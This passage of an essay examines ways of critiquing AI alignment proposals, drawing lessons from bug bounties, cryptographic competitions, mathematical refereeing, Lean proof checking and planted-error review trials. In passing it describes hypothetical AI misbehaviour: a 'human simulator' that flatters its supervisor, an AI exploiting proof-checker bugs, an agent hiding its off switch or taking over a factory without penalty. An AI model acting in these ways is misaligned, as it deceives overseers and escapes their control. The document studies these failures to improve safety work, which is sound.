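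The organisers replied that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these problems, as few researchers had. They agreed that exact criteria and a more varied panel would be better, other things being equal, but did not think anyone had defined the problems well enough for exact criteria.

### Paying people to write critiques

AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment proposals, runs contests in which entrants write critiques of them. Its *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* offered a prize fund of $500, and a later event offered $1,000. Participants in one event wrote more than 40 critiques and narrowed them down to 11, but afterwards the organisers were still advertising for people to assess them in *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*.

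For the event in December 2023, the judges included Soares, the DeepMind researcher Ramana Kumar and Peter Park of MIT. They did not know who had written each critique. *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* published their scores out of 10, and these are the results for four of the critiques:

| Proposal criticised | Accuracy scores from other judges | Soares's score |
|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers | 9, 7, 4 | 2 |
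| Training on people's preferences without a separate reward model | 8, 5 | 5 |
| Training a model on an AI's feedback, guided by written principles | 4.5, 3 | 2 |
| Removing an agent's reason to control certain things | 8, 8 | 2 |

Soares and the other judges were scoring different things, which explains much of the gap between their scores. He wanted critics to ask whether a proposal would still work for AI capable of killing everyone, and found most of the critiques shallow. He said a compelling critique of the fourth proposal might find clever holes in it, as MIRI had once done with utility indifference. The other judges also disagreed among themselves. They gave the first critique accuracy scores ranging from 4 to 9, though accuracy should have been the easiest quality to agree on.

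Another critique of the first proposal raised the human simulator again, a model that flatters its supervisor and gives the same answers as an honest one wherever the supervisor can check. One anonymous judge thought the experiments had already weakened that worry, because the strong model did not simply copy the weak model's errors. This result would not defeat the counterexample under ARC's rules, but it matters for estimating how likely training is to produce a human simulator. Contest organizers therefore have to tell judges whether to consider how likely a failure is or only whether it is possible.

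With only one judge, there is no disagreement and decisions may be more consistent, but they depend entirely on what that person thinks is important. For example, *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes a new fund whose sole manager set out to give away between $50,000 and $150,000 in one round.

The AI-Plans website also turns critiques into a score for each proposal. As *AI-Plans.com* explains, users vote on each critique, and the votes of more trusted users count for more. The site then calculates

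score = total for critiques describing strengths − total for critiques describing weaknesses

Suppose a proposal has three strengths worth 4 points each and one fatal flaw worth 10. It scores 12 − 10 = 2, the same as a sound proposal with one minor strength worth 2 points. Under ARC's rule, the flaw alone would be enough to reject it. Authors can choose which critiques to address when revising, so a popular proposal could keep both its fatal flaw and its positive score.

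## What security bug bounties show

Many software companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers of money to anyone who reports a security flaw in a product. Netscape ran an early one in 1995, and researchers have since studied bounties in far more detail than prizes for critiques of AI. A software company can check a report by running the product, while judges in an alignment contest usually have no working AI on which to test a critique.

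### From report to repair

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion copies in use. The project paid bounties from 2019 until January 2026 and has published unusually full accounts of how it handles reports. A typical bounty works like this:

1. The owner sets the scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw count. curl's policy, for example, rules out attacks that nobody could carry out on existing hardware.
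2. A finder sends in a report, usually in private so that criminals cannot use it.
3. The owner's security team tries to reproduce the flaw.
4. The team rates its severity. curl has four levels, from low to critical, which depend on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much harm it could do.
5. The owner pays the finder.
6. Developers repair the flaw, release a new version and publish a description that credits the finder.

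HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme for open-source software, paid only after the maintainers had fixed and disclosed the flaw (HackerOne, 2026). It gave 80% of the reward to the first finder and 20% to the project.

Alignment contests mostly lack the third step. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, asks finders for a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the flaw when the team runs it. The team can later turn it into an automatic test. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could, in rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report included a packaged system for repeating the attack, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. Apple likewise asks for a working exploit, and GitHub tells newcomers to build a working demonstration before submitting.

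Running the software shows whether a flaw exists, but people can still disagree about how much it matters. One reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. Nobody disputed the bug, and Stenberg's team fixed it in December 2025. But the team declined to list it as a vulnerability, because such addresses are illegal in the internet's naming system and an attacker would normally need access to the victim's machine or network to exploit the mistake. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times between February and June 2026, then agreed with the team.

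In ARC's contest, a counterexample like this would have counted, because the breaker could use any possible world, however unlikely. curl's maintainers have to consider likelihood because every vulnerability they announce makes work for security teams around the world.

### What the money buys

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for two web browsers:

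| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Both schemes were good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers. Most people who earned a reward had earned only one, and finding flaws did not usually pay as well as a job. About a quarter of the browsers' published repairs therefore came from a crowd of mostly occasional contributors.

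Chrome's bounty program usually paid little but offered a chance of a large reward, while Firefox's paid fixed amounts. Chrome's program found more than twice as many flaws per dollar. This does not show that its way of paying was better, because the browsers had different designs and Firefox had far more critical-severity flaws.

A change at Google allows a better test of what higher rewards do. In July 2024 it roughly tripled the top reward in its main bounty, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the least important products unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues, who all worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). They counted 957 confirmed flaws from 487 people.

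The total number of flaws rose from about 37 a month to about 50. Flaws in the most sensitive products rose much faster, from 6 in the first 18 months to 20 in the next six months. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7. There was no significant change in two other Google bounties, whose published rewards stayed the same.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, and most newcomers never found a flaw. But a small group who joined after the increase were unusually productive. Existing participants did not find more flaws overall, but more of what they found was valuable. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants come across flaws during other work and would report them anyway, while a few professionals choose their targets partly by the pay.

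The rise in the total number of flaws found is less certain than the rise in serious ones. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards, and the publicity may have brought in extra reports. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the flaws, the increase in the total disappeared but the increase in the most valuable kinds remained. They also could not know how many flaws there were to find in each period. Still, the pattern suggests that an organiser who wants serious flaws should spend most of the money on rewards for them.

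### Whether critics find the same flaws

Adding a critic helps little if everyone notices the same things. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, using more than 31,000 valid reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They counted a rediscovery when someone reported a flaw that another person had already reported.

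| | Flaws found again | Outside finders | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, public versions | 8.6% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, test versions | 4.3% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, public versions | 9.3% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, test versions | 12.4% | 285 | 103 |

More than a thousand outsiders reported flaws in Chromium's public versions, but fewer than one flaw in eleven was found by more than one person. This is partly because nobody can rediscover a flaw once developers have repaired it. But even for unrepaired flaws, the chance of rediscovery fell quickly after the first few days. Atefi and colleagues concluded that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and that others may stay hidden for a long time. Researchers can use rediscovery rates to estimate how many flaws remain, although the estimate depends on how independently people search.

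Outsiders also found different kinds of flaws than the companies' own staff did. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that read or wrote outside its allotted block of memory, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory the program had already released. This is evidence that a bounty brings in reports of flaws that an internal team would have missed, at least for a while.

Neither group's findings matched the flaws attackers exploited. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. Outside finders rarely reported flaws in the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often. With so few cases, the mismatch could be partly due to chance, but it is a reason not to judge a group of critics only by how many flaws they find.

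### The flood of AI-written reports

curl's bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In most years, more than 15% of the reports it received were right. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, as people sent in long AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg wrote that these could take a long time to disprove and were wearing his team down. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to make things up.

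The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped taking submissions on 27 March. HackerOne said AI had helped people find flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, relied on the same fund and announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it had paused its own bounty.

In June, Apple limited how many open reports each person could have. Anyone who reaches the limit reportedly has to wait 30 days or ask for a larger allowance (Ticong, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, 2026). The limit soon stopped a security company called Bynario from reporting a real exploit, which could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, because the company had already sent five reports that year. Apple later contacted Bynario and began reviewing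 its reports, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

On 27 July, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public part and a private part (GitHub, 2026). Anyone can still enter the public part, which pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, but people without a good record get at most four submissions to establish one. Those who have found one critical flaw, or seven minor ones, can join the private part, which pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw. Google went further on 1 October and stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and said the vast majority were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

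By then, however, the reports to curl had improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that invalid AI reports had stopped being a problem in March. The share of reports describing a real vulnerability was back to 15% or 16%, although nearly all reporters were now using AI. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

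The reports were better but made more work, because they also arrived at twice the rate of 2025. A period that had once brought 100 reports, with fewer than 5 real vulnerabilities among them, now brought 200 reports with about 30. Each vulnerability needed a fix and a public description. By early summer, Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on reports.

The curl project accepted no security reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly its best decision in a long while and knew of no resulting harm, though he said it was too early to be sure. From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepted that some users would be exposed for slightly longer.

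By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had paid for in nearly seven years. Money may still matter, since AI had made searching much easier and some of the people searching were already paid a salary to do it. Curl's unpaid reports were good while Google's paid ones were mostly invalid, which suggests that rewards attract bad reports. But Ruby, Node.js and Rails were also paying bounties in 2025 and their reports did not increase much, so rewards cannot fully explain the bad reports.

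AI critics also tend to overstate the severity of what they find. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a scan of curl's code that the project requested from Anthropic. On 5 November, an automatic email reported 45 vulnerabilities. The team accepted only 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing. Three others were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

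### Competitions to design secure codes

Bounties mostly test finished products. In a cryptographic competition, critics attack a published design, which is closer to what critics of AI objectives do. The designer describes a method of encryption or digital signature and states how much computing an attacker would need to break it. Critics then look for an attack that needs less computing.

The largest recent example began in 2016, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for cryptographic methods that would resist quantum computers. At the end of 2017 it published 69 submissions and invited everyone to attack them. NIST offered no prize money, but entrants had a reason to break their rivals' designs, and a successful attack makes a good research paper.

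Within days, critics posted programs that broke some of the designs. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted that by 2023 about half of the 69 had fallen short of the required security, at least in their smallest versions. That included about a quarter of the designs that had survived the first round, which lasted just over a year.

Two of the later failures were more surprising. Rainbow, a signature method based on a design from 2005, had reached the final group when Ward Beullens found an attack in February 2022 that could recover a secret key for the smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. On 5 July that year, NIST advanced an encryption method called SIKE to a fourth round of study. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour, using a single processor core.

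SIKE was based on a design published in 2011, so specialists had had eleven years to study it. To let two people agree on a key, it revealed some extra information about each person's secret. Castryck and Decru combined that information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew well.

The competition still worked, because both attacks came before NIST had standardized either method. Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's program, and SIKE's designers soon accepted that people should not use SIKE. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version of SIKE, and it paid Castryck and Decru the prize.

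But SIKE's history is a reason for caution about any design that has merely survived for a long time, because the number of years matters less than whether anyone with the right knowledge has examined it. SIKE lasted eleven years while specialists tried to break it, and the flaw was there throughout. Harms's formula for human power lasted 528 days, but few people were checking the mathematics.

### Running a bounty for AI objectives

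Some AI designs would suit a bounty well. A proposer could publish a formula, state what the agent can do and list which outcomes count as harmful. The prize would go to anyone who described a harmful policy that scores higher than the intended one and showed the calculation. The ruinous AI that broke Harms's formula would have qualified. The dispute over Holtman's corrigible agent might have made more progress under such a rule, because Wentworth would have had to work through his petrol-car example before claiming a flaw.

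A calculation of this kind can serve as a reproducer, but only where the design determines what the agent will do. It would not settle the argument over Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward, which depended on what goals an agent would develop during training. No one could run the vault's AI, either, to see whether it produced an honest reporter or a human simulator. Experiments on smaller models can give some evidence, but both sides can reasonably disagree about whether a more capable system would behave the same way.

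Severity would also be harder to rate. Stenberg's team has seen more than a thousand reports and often compares a new flaw with ones it has judged before. Nobody has a comparable record of powerful AI systems going wrong.

The evidence on rediscovery and the break of SIKE both favour recruiting critics with different training over adding more people from the same forum. ARC's entrants had read much of the same material, and their entries mostly overlapped. Google's experience suggests that a large reward for the most serious flaws could attract a few very able people from elsewhere. They would need a precise scope because they would not share the forum's unwritten assumptions about what an AI can do.

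Checking the entries could cost more than the prizes. Suppose an expert needs four hours to assess each objection to an AI design. If 5% of the objections are sound, as at curl in 2025, experts spend 80 hours for every real flaw they confirm. At 15%, they still spend about 27 hours. AI can now write plausible objections in any quantity, and for many of them no program or calculation could quickly expose a mistake.

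Limiting newcomers until they have a good record, which was GitHub's answer, would reduce this burden but also hinder the outsiders a bounty is supposed to attract. It might have shut out the teenager who wrote the note on correlated evidence in debate. A less restrictive option is to require a worked example with every entry and pay the people who check the entries. The Internet Bug Bounty set aside a fifth of each reward for the projects that made the repairs, but even that was not enough once AI sped up the search for bugs.

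## What mathematical refereeing and proof checking show

Mathematicians also judge arguments that nobody can test by running a program, and they have organised this work for far longer than alignment researchers have. A journal editor who receives a proof asks a referee whether it is correct and worth publishing. More recently, mathematicians have started using computers to check proofs, and in 2026 this worked on some of the longest proofs ever written.

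### What referees do with a proof

The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, along with 100 detailed referee reports. The editors, who also referee papers, said that refereeing one usually takes them eight to ten hours. Some had spent 50 hours on a single paper, and one person had done nothing else for about six weeks. Because the work is so slow, most journals ask only one referee to do it.

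Most referees don't read a proof line by line. They work out its structure and then go to the step where they expect the difficulty to be. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, having thought about the problem before and knowing where "the action has to be". Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods behind it, or when the proof suddenly becomes less detailed. They skip what seems plausible. One read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and admitted to simply believing the second.

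Referees rarely find an outright mistake. More often they report a gap because they cannot see how the author got from one line to the next. The author may be able to fill it with a few sentences, or may discover that it can't be filled. Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks looking for the error in a paper they both believed was wrong, and did not find it. Wentworth was in a similar position after only an hour with Holtman's corrigibility paper.

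A companion paper, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), describes how editors at leading journals first ask a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the result would be worth publishing if it were true. This can take as little as a minute. Only if the opinion is favourable does someone else, often a younger mathematician, check the proof. Most rejected papers are turned down because they are not interesting enough, so a rejection is little evidence about whether the mathematics is right.

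Editors disagree about how much checking to expect. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five wanted them to check some. On average, the editors thought that 52% of referees did a good job of checking. With so few replies, these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that refereeing does not guarantee correctness.

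The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson was harsher, writing in 2008 that "many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed". He said the typical referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. He often found mistakes in published articles and called the literature unreliable. The London Mathematical Society took the opposite view in 2011, telling a parliamentary committee that experts can determine whether an argument is correct and complete, with "no room for disagreement".

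Most of Greiffenhagen's editors were somewhere in between. They knew that published papers contain mistakes, but they thought serious ones were rare and trusted a refereed paper more than an unrefereed one. One reason to believe them is that a serious mistake in a top journal is unusual enough for people to tell stories about it. This is weak evidence, though, because people can only tell stories about mistakes that someone has found.

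Geist and colleagues also measured how much referees agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.78 at a mathematics conference, between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven theoretical computer science conferences, and 0.13 on average across four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science. But two referees can agree because they like the same topics, or because neither read the proof, so high agreement does not show that they would catch an error.

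### Why acceptance is a first step

Mathematicians usually find errors later, when they try to use a result in their own work. Often the author finds the error, as Harms did with his formula for human power. While checking the printer's proofs of a paper accepted by a leading journal, one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake that the referee had missed, and withdrew the paper. Someone else proved the result two years later.

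The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, but pays only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. Time exposes errors only if people are reading the paper, so an error in a paper that nobody uses can remain indefinitely.

Designs for AI objectives mostly lack this second test. Mathematicians can use a theorem about prime numbers directly in their own proofs, but nobody has yet built a powerful AI around Nayebi's five terms or Thornley's preferences. A few theorists do build on each other's designs, which is how Chen, Li and Xun came to repair the debate theorem.

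### The gap in Wiles's proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles announced a proof on 23 June 1993 in Cambridge, after working on it for about seven years, almost entirely in secret. Earlier that year he had gone through part of the argument in a lecture course at Princeton. His colleague Nick Katz attended and noticed nothing wrong.

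Katz then became one of six referees, each responsible for part of a manuscript of about 200 pages. He and another mathematician, Luc Illusie, spent the summer on their chapter and emailed Wiles questions almost every day, most of which Wiles could answer easily. On 23 August, two months after the announcement, Katz asked about a step where the proof needed an upper limit on the size of a mathematical object called a group. The method Wiles had adapted did not supply that limit. He worked on the problem with his former student Richard Taylor and found a way around it on 19 September 1994, almost thirteen months after Katz's question.

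Katz had heard the faulty argument in the lectures without objecting. He caught the flaw when he had to check every line and could keep asking questions until he understood. Many readers of a forum post are like Katz at the lectures, which helps explain why their silence is weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

Nobody could have refuted Wiles's proof with a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem is true. The only way to find the fault was to follow the argument closely.

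### Six days with Deolalikar's draft

On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, emailed colleagues a draft of about 100 pages claiming to prove that P ≠ NP. This would mean that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. Within two days people were discussing the draft on blogs, chiefly the computer scientist Richard Lipton's, and they soon set up a wiki to collect the objections.

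Deolalikar had studied k-SAT, the problem of setting many true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds. A typical condition requires at least one of several variables to be true. When the list is long enough, the solutions to a random problem of this kind split into many widely scattered clusters. He argued that no problem that can be solved quickly could have solutions arranged in such a complicated way.

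Readers including Terence Tao and Ryan Williams doubted that Deolalikar's argument could distinguish hard problems from easy ones. A test case was k-XORSAT, in which each condition requires an odd number of its variables to be true. Its solutions scatter in much the same way as those of k-SAT, but it is easy to solve. Combining two conditions removes a variable, so a problem with 100 variables needs at most about 100 rounds, instead of a search through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If Deolalikar's reasoning worked for k-SAT, it seemed to show that k-XORSAT was hard too, which is false.

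On 12 August, Lipton published a letter in which Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic the draft relied on, explained where the argument went wrong. Deolalikar had meant to describe every quick method of computation in logical terms, but his description covered only a restricted class of them. He revised the draft and said he would send it to a journal, but no corrected proof appeared.

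The k-XORSAT objection showed that something was wrong before anyone had agreed on which step had failed. Shah used a similar test on impact penalties when he pointed out that a penalty forbidding every action would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements. A critic of an AI design can likewise apply a safety argument to a design that everyone knows is unsafe and check whether the same reasoning would imply that this design is safe too. This can take minutes, and it suits informal discussion better than Katz's kind of reading.

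But the blogs were faster than informal critique usually is. Deolalikar had claimed to solve one of the seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize, and some of the best people in the field put aside their own work to read his proof. Kosoy's long technical post on the Alignment Forum did not get that kind of attention.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant removes the need for a patient reader to check the steps of a proof. Lean, the best known, dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before, so an author cannot skip a step by writing "it is easy to see".

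Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem stated for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof. Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's AI-generated proof of the theorem uses the right version, which requires a, b and c to be greater than zero.

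A statement that is too weak is harder to notice than a false one, which at least causes trouble for anyone who tries to prove it. If someone required a, b and c all to be odd, the theorem would be correct but almost worthless, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it, because two odd numbers add up to an even one.

People therefore have to read the statement even when a computer has checked the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. The Xena post discusses 290 of the results with code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

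Proof checkers can have faults too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and turned up several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem would exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless asked to. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

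### Two very long proofs

That checker was ready just in time. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, on four grounds:

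1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Katz had needed two months to find the gap in one chapter. The community could move this fast because people had already agreed on how to state the hypothesis in Lean, and nobody had to understand the proof.

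On 26 October, Axiom Math, a company that uses AI for mathematics, announced a formal version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

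The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and omitted conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it differently in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

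A central result in algebra therefore relied on a false step for forty years. Nathanson could fairly cite this case, but so could the editors who trust widely used results, because the theorem survived. Using a theorem is a good test of whether it is true, since a false one is likely to contradict something eventually, but it is a much weaker test of the proof.

The definitions are now the least examined part of the classification. To know what the formal theorem states, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The Xena post reports that, as of mid-November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those groups carefully. Its author thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it.

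A proof that compiles in Lean is good evidence against one kind of error. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. But if a definition had let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and Lean would accept it. A theorem that every top-scoring policy is safe would have the same problem. If the definition of "safe" were too strict, the proof would fail and someone would investigate, but the proof would succeed if the definition were too loose, such as one that forbids an AI from breaking its off switch but allows it to hide the switch.

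A formal proof can also differ from the written one it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. An AI can change the argument while making a proof compile in Lean, so a proof that compiles does not show that the original text was sound. This matters if readers rely on the text to explain why a design is safe.

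### What this would catch in an AI objective

Formal checking is most useful against formula flaws. A proposer who believes that obedience scores highest under some formula can state this as a theorem and try to prove it. If the claim is false, as Harms's was, the proposer cannot complete the proof, and the step where they get stuck may suggest the counterexample. The original theorem about prover-estimator debate would have failed in the same way. But formal checking covers only the claims someone thinks to state, so a proof that obedience scores higher than three particular alternatives would compile even if a fourth scored higher than obedience.

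Some AI safety results already have formal proofs, including a Lean proof of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's main theorem about doubly-efficient debate. An error in the theorem's logic is therefore very unlikely, but the proof does not show whether an AI could write out the very long arguments that the protocol needs.

Assumption gaps are easier to see in a formal theorem, because it has to list every condition it uses. In Lean, for example, Irving and his co-authors would have had to state in some form that their debaters must have similar abilities. But Lean does not check whether the conditions are realistic, so a formal version of the off-switch theorem would be valid even if no one were rational.

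An assumption can even contain the conclusion. For example, "if an agent never resists shutdown, it will let people shut it down" has a one-line proof. In a real project, technical names may hide the repetition. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes a program that flags any assumption sharing too many terms with the conclusion, and another that looks for suspicious names such as "Bridge" or "Assumptions". People who propose AI designs could add a simple check by giving one realistic set of numbers that meets every condition. Trying this with Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds would soon show that it excludes agents that care much about the future.

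A formal language can also make a flawed definition harder to notice. Turner's impact penalty divides the change in an agent's abilities by the total it could score on its auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Suppose a robot's auxiliary goals are painting walls and stacking crates, and it can at first do neither, so this total is 0. Taking over a factory would let it score 40 on painting and 26 on stacking, a change of 66. On paper, 66 ÷ 0 has no value, and a reader would probably notice. Lean's library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so the takeover would incur no penalty. A theorem that the robot never takes an action with a large penalty would still hold if the robot took over the factory.

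*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) classifies such mismatches between formal and informal statements. One type concerns the scope of a variable and occurred in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres. For example, "in every situation, some command stops the AI" sounds similar to "some command stops the AI in every situation". If "halt" works only in the laboratory and "stop" works only in the factory, the first is true and the second is false. An operator who doesn't know which command applies needs the second to be true.

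Formal checking misses most feasibility gaps. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses three standard axioms, and one of them, Classical.choice, lets a mathematician pick an object known to exist without giving any way to compute it. This is normal in mathematics, but it means that a theorem that a suitable overseer exists would pass the checker even if nobody could ever build or train one. The proof for prover-estimator debate already has this weakness on paper.

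### Who reads the statement

As computers take over the steps of a proof, the scarce work is deciding whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes the "semantic debt" that builds up when people skip this work and build further results on unexamined definitions. The code keeps compiling, but users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on. Blanchet (2026), in *PaperFormalizer*, presents a tool that formalises a paper and stops to ask the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, on the grounds that only the author knows which one is meant.

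Someone who proposes an AI objective may not know exactly what they mean by it. Soares and colleagues had to assume a utility function for safe shutdown because nobody could write one, and asking them what they meant by it would not have produced a definition. It is therefore useful for a referee to disagree with the author about what counts as harm, and refereeing in group theory has no close equivalent to this.

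The Alignment Journal could organise this kind of reading. If a review takes the eight to ten hours that mathematicians report, the journal's planned fee of $500 to $2,000 works out to $50 to $250 an hour. At 50 hours it is only $10 to $40 an hour, which may not buy the kind of attention Katz gave Wiles's proof. The money would go further if authors supplied a formal proof and the reviewer read only the definitions and assumptions. Harms's simplified formula fits on one line, while the definitions for the classification of finite simple groups take 5,600 lines. But two of the formula's symbols stand for everything a person values, and no library has a vetted definition of that.

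## Measuring whether a critique process works

The cases described so far cannot show whether an open forum, a prize contest or a journal with paid reviewers catches most of the flaws in AI designs, because they include only flaws that somebody found. If critics have found ten flaws, the total could be 12 or 100, and the list of ten would look the same.

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many flaws the critics missed. They can plant the flaws themselves, or estimate the number from how often separate critics find the same ones. They can also measure how long known flaws lasted, which is easier but does not give a rate.

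### Planting errors

Medical researchers have tested journal reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes. *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?* (Sullivan, 2024) reports that in 1998 William Baxt and colleagues invented a trial of a migraine drug and filled the report with errors. In another trial that year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial, in which reviewers for the BMJ received three altered papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

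| Trial | Serious errors planted | Reviews | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt | 10 | 203 | about 34% |
| Godlee | 8 | 221 | 25% |
| Schroter | 9 in each paper | 418 to 522 per paper | 29% to 33% |

A favourable review was weak evidence that a paper was sound. The 15 reviewers who recommended accepting Baxt's invented paper had found 17% of its serious errors on average, compared with 39% for the 117 who wanted to reject it. About two thirds of all reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that 16% of reviewers in Godlee's trial found none of the weaknesses.

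Simple changes to the process made little difference. Schroter and colleagues found that training reviewers had small effects. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that such training may slightly improve error detection. Godlee's reviewers found no more weaknesses when they had to sign their reports, or when the journal hid the authors' names. Whether they knew they were in a study also had no significant effect. An organiser could therefore probably tell critics about a test in advance, as long as the critics don't learn which papers have planted errors.

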